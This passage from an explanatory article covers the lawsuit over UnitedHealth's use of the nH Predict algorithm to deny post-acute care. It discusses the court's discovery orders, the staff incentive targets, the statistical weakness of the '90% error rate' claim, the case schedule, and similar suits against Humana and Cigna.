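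The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, reflects this. UnitedHealth has to hand over documents about:

- how nH Predict works, and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
- how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it
- how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care
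- how much money the company expected to save on this kind of care
- government investigations into its use of AI for these claims

The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce nH Predict's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. An engineer asked to explain one of the program's estimates would probably ask for these materials first.

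The documents on staff incentives could matter most. Potter reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, a record that a person reviewed each case could be accurate but still misleading, because the reviewer had little freedom to disagree with the projection.

The court's order also cites outcome statistics from a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using its subsidiary naviHealth and naviHealth's program, nH Predict. That increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show which denials were wrong.

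The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is much less reliable. As Potter explains, the figure comes from the complaint and covers only denials that patients appealed, about 0.2% of the total. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate among the rest may well be lower than 90%. But the low number of appeals is also a problem for anyone who relies on patients to catch errors.

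The case is still far from a verdict. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company had until 29 April 2026 to produce tens of thousands of documents. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek permission to represent all affected members. It sets the trial-ready date at around 6 December 2027, four years after the case began.

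In August 2026 the plaintiffs and UnitedHealth were arguing about a possible new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that UnitedHealth raised it too late. It also sets out one way to calculate damages, based on how much members overpaid for policies that promised a kind of review they did not get. If the court accepts this theory, the plaintiffs may not need to prove that each denial was medically wrong or show how the program reached any particular estimate.

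Potter reports that two other large insurers face similar lawsuits. Humana also used nH Predict, and the case against it makes nearly identical allegations. The complaint against Cigna concerns a different system, PxDx, which allegedly let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. Cigna is fighting the case. If Cigna's logs confirm that rate, they would be strong evidence that the doctors did not read the files, however good an explanation the system could have given them.
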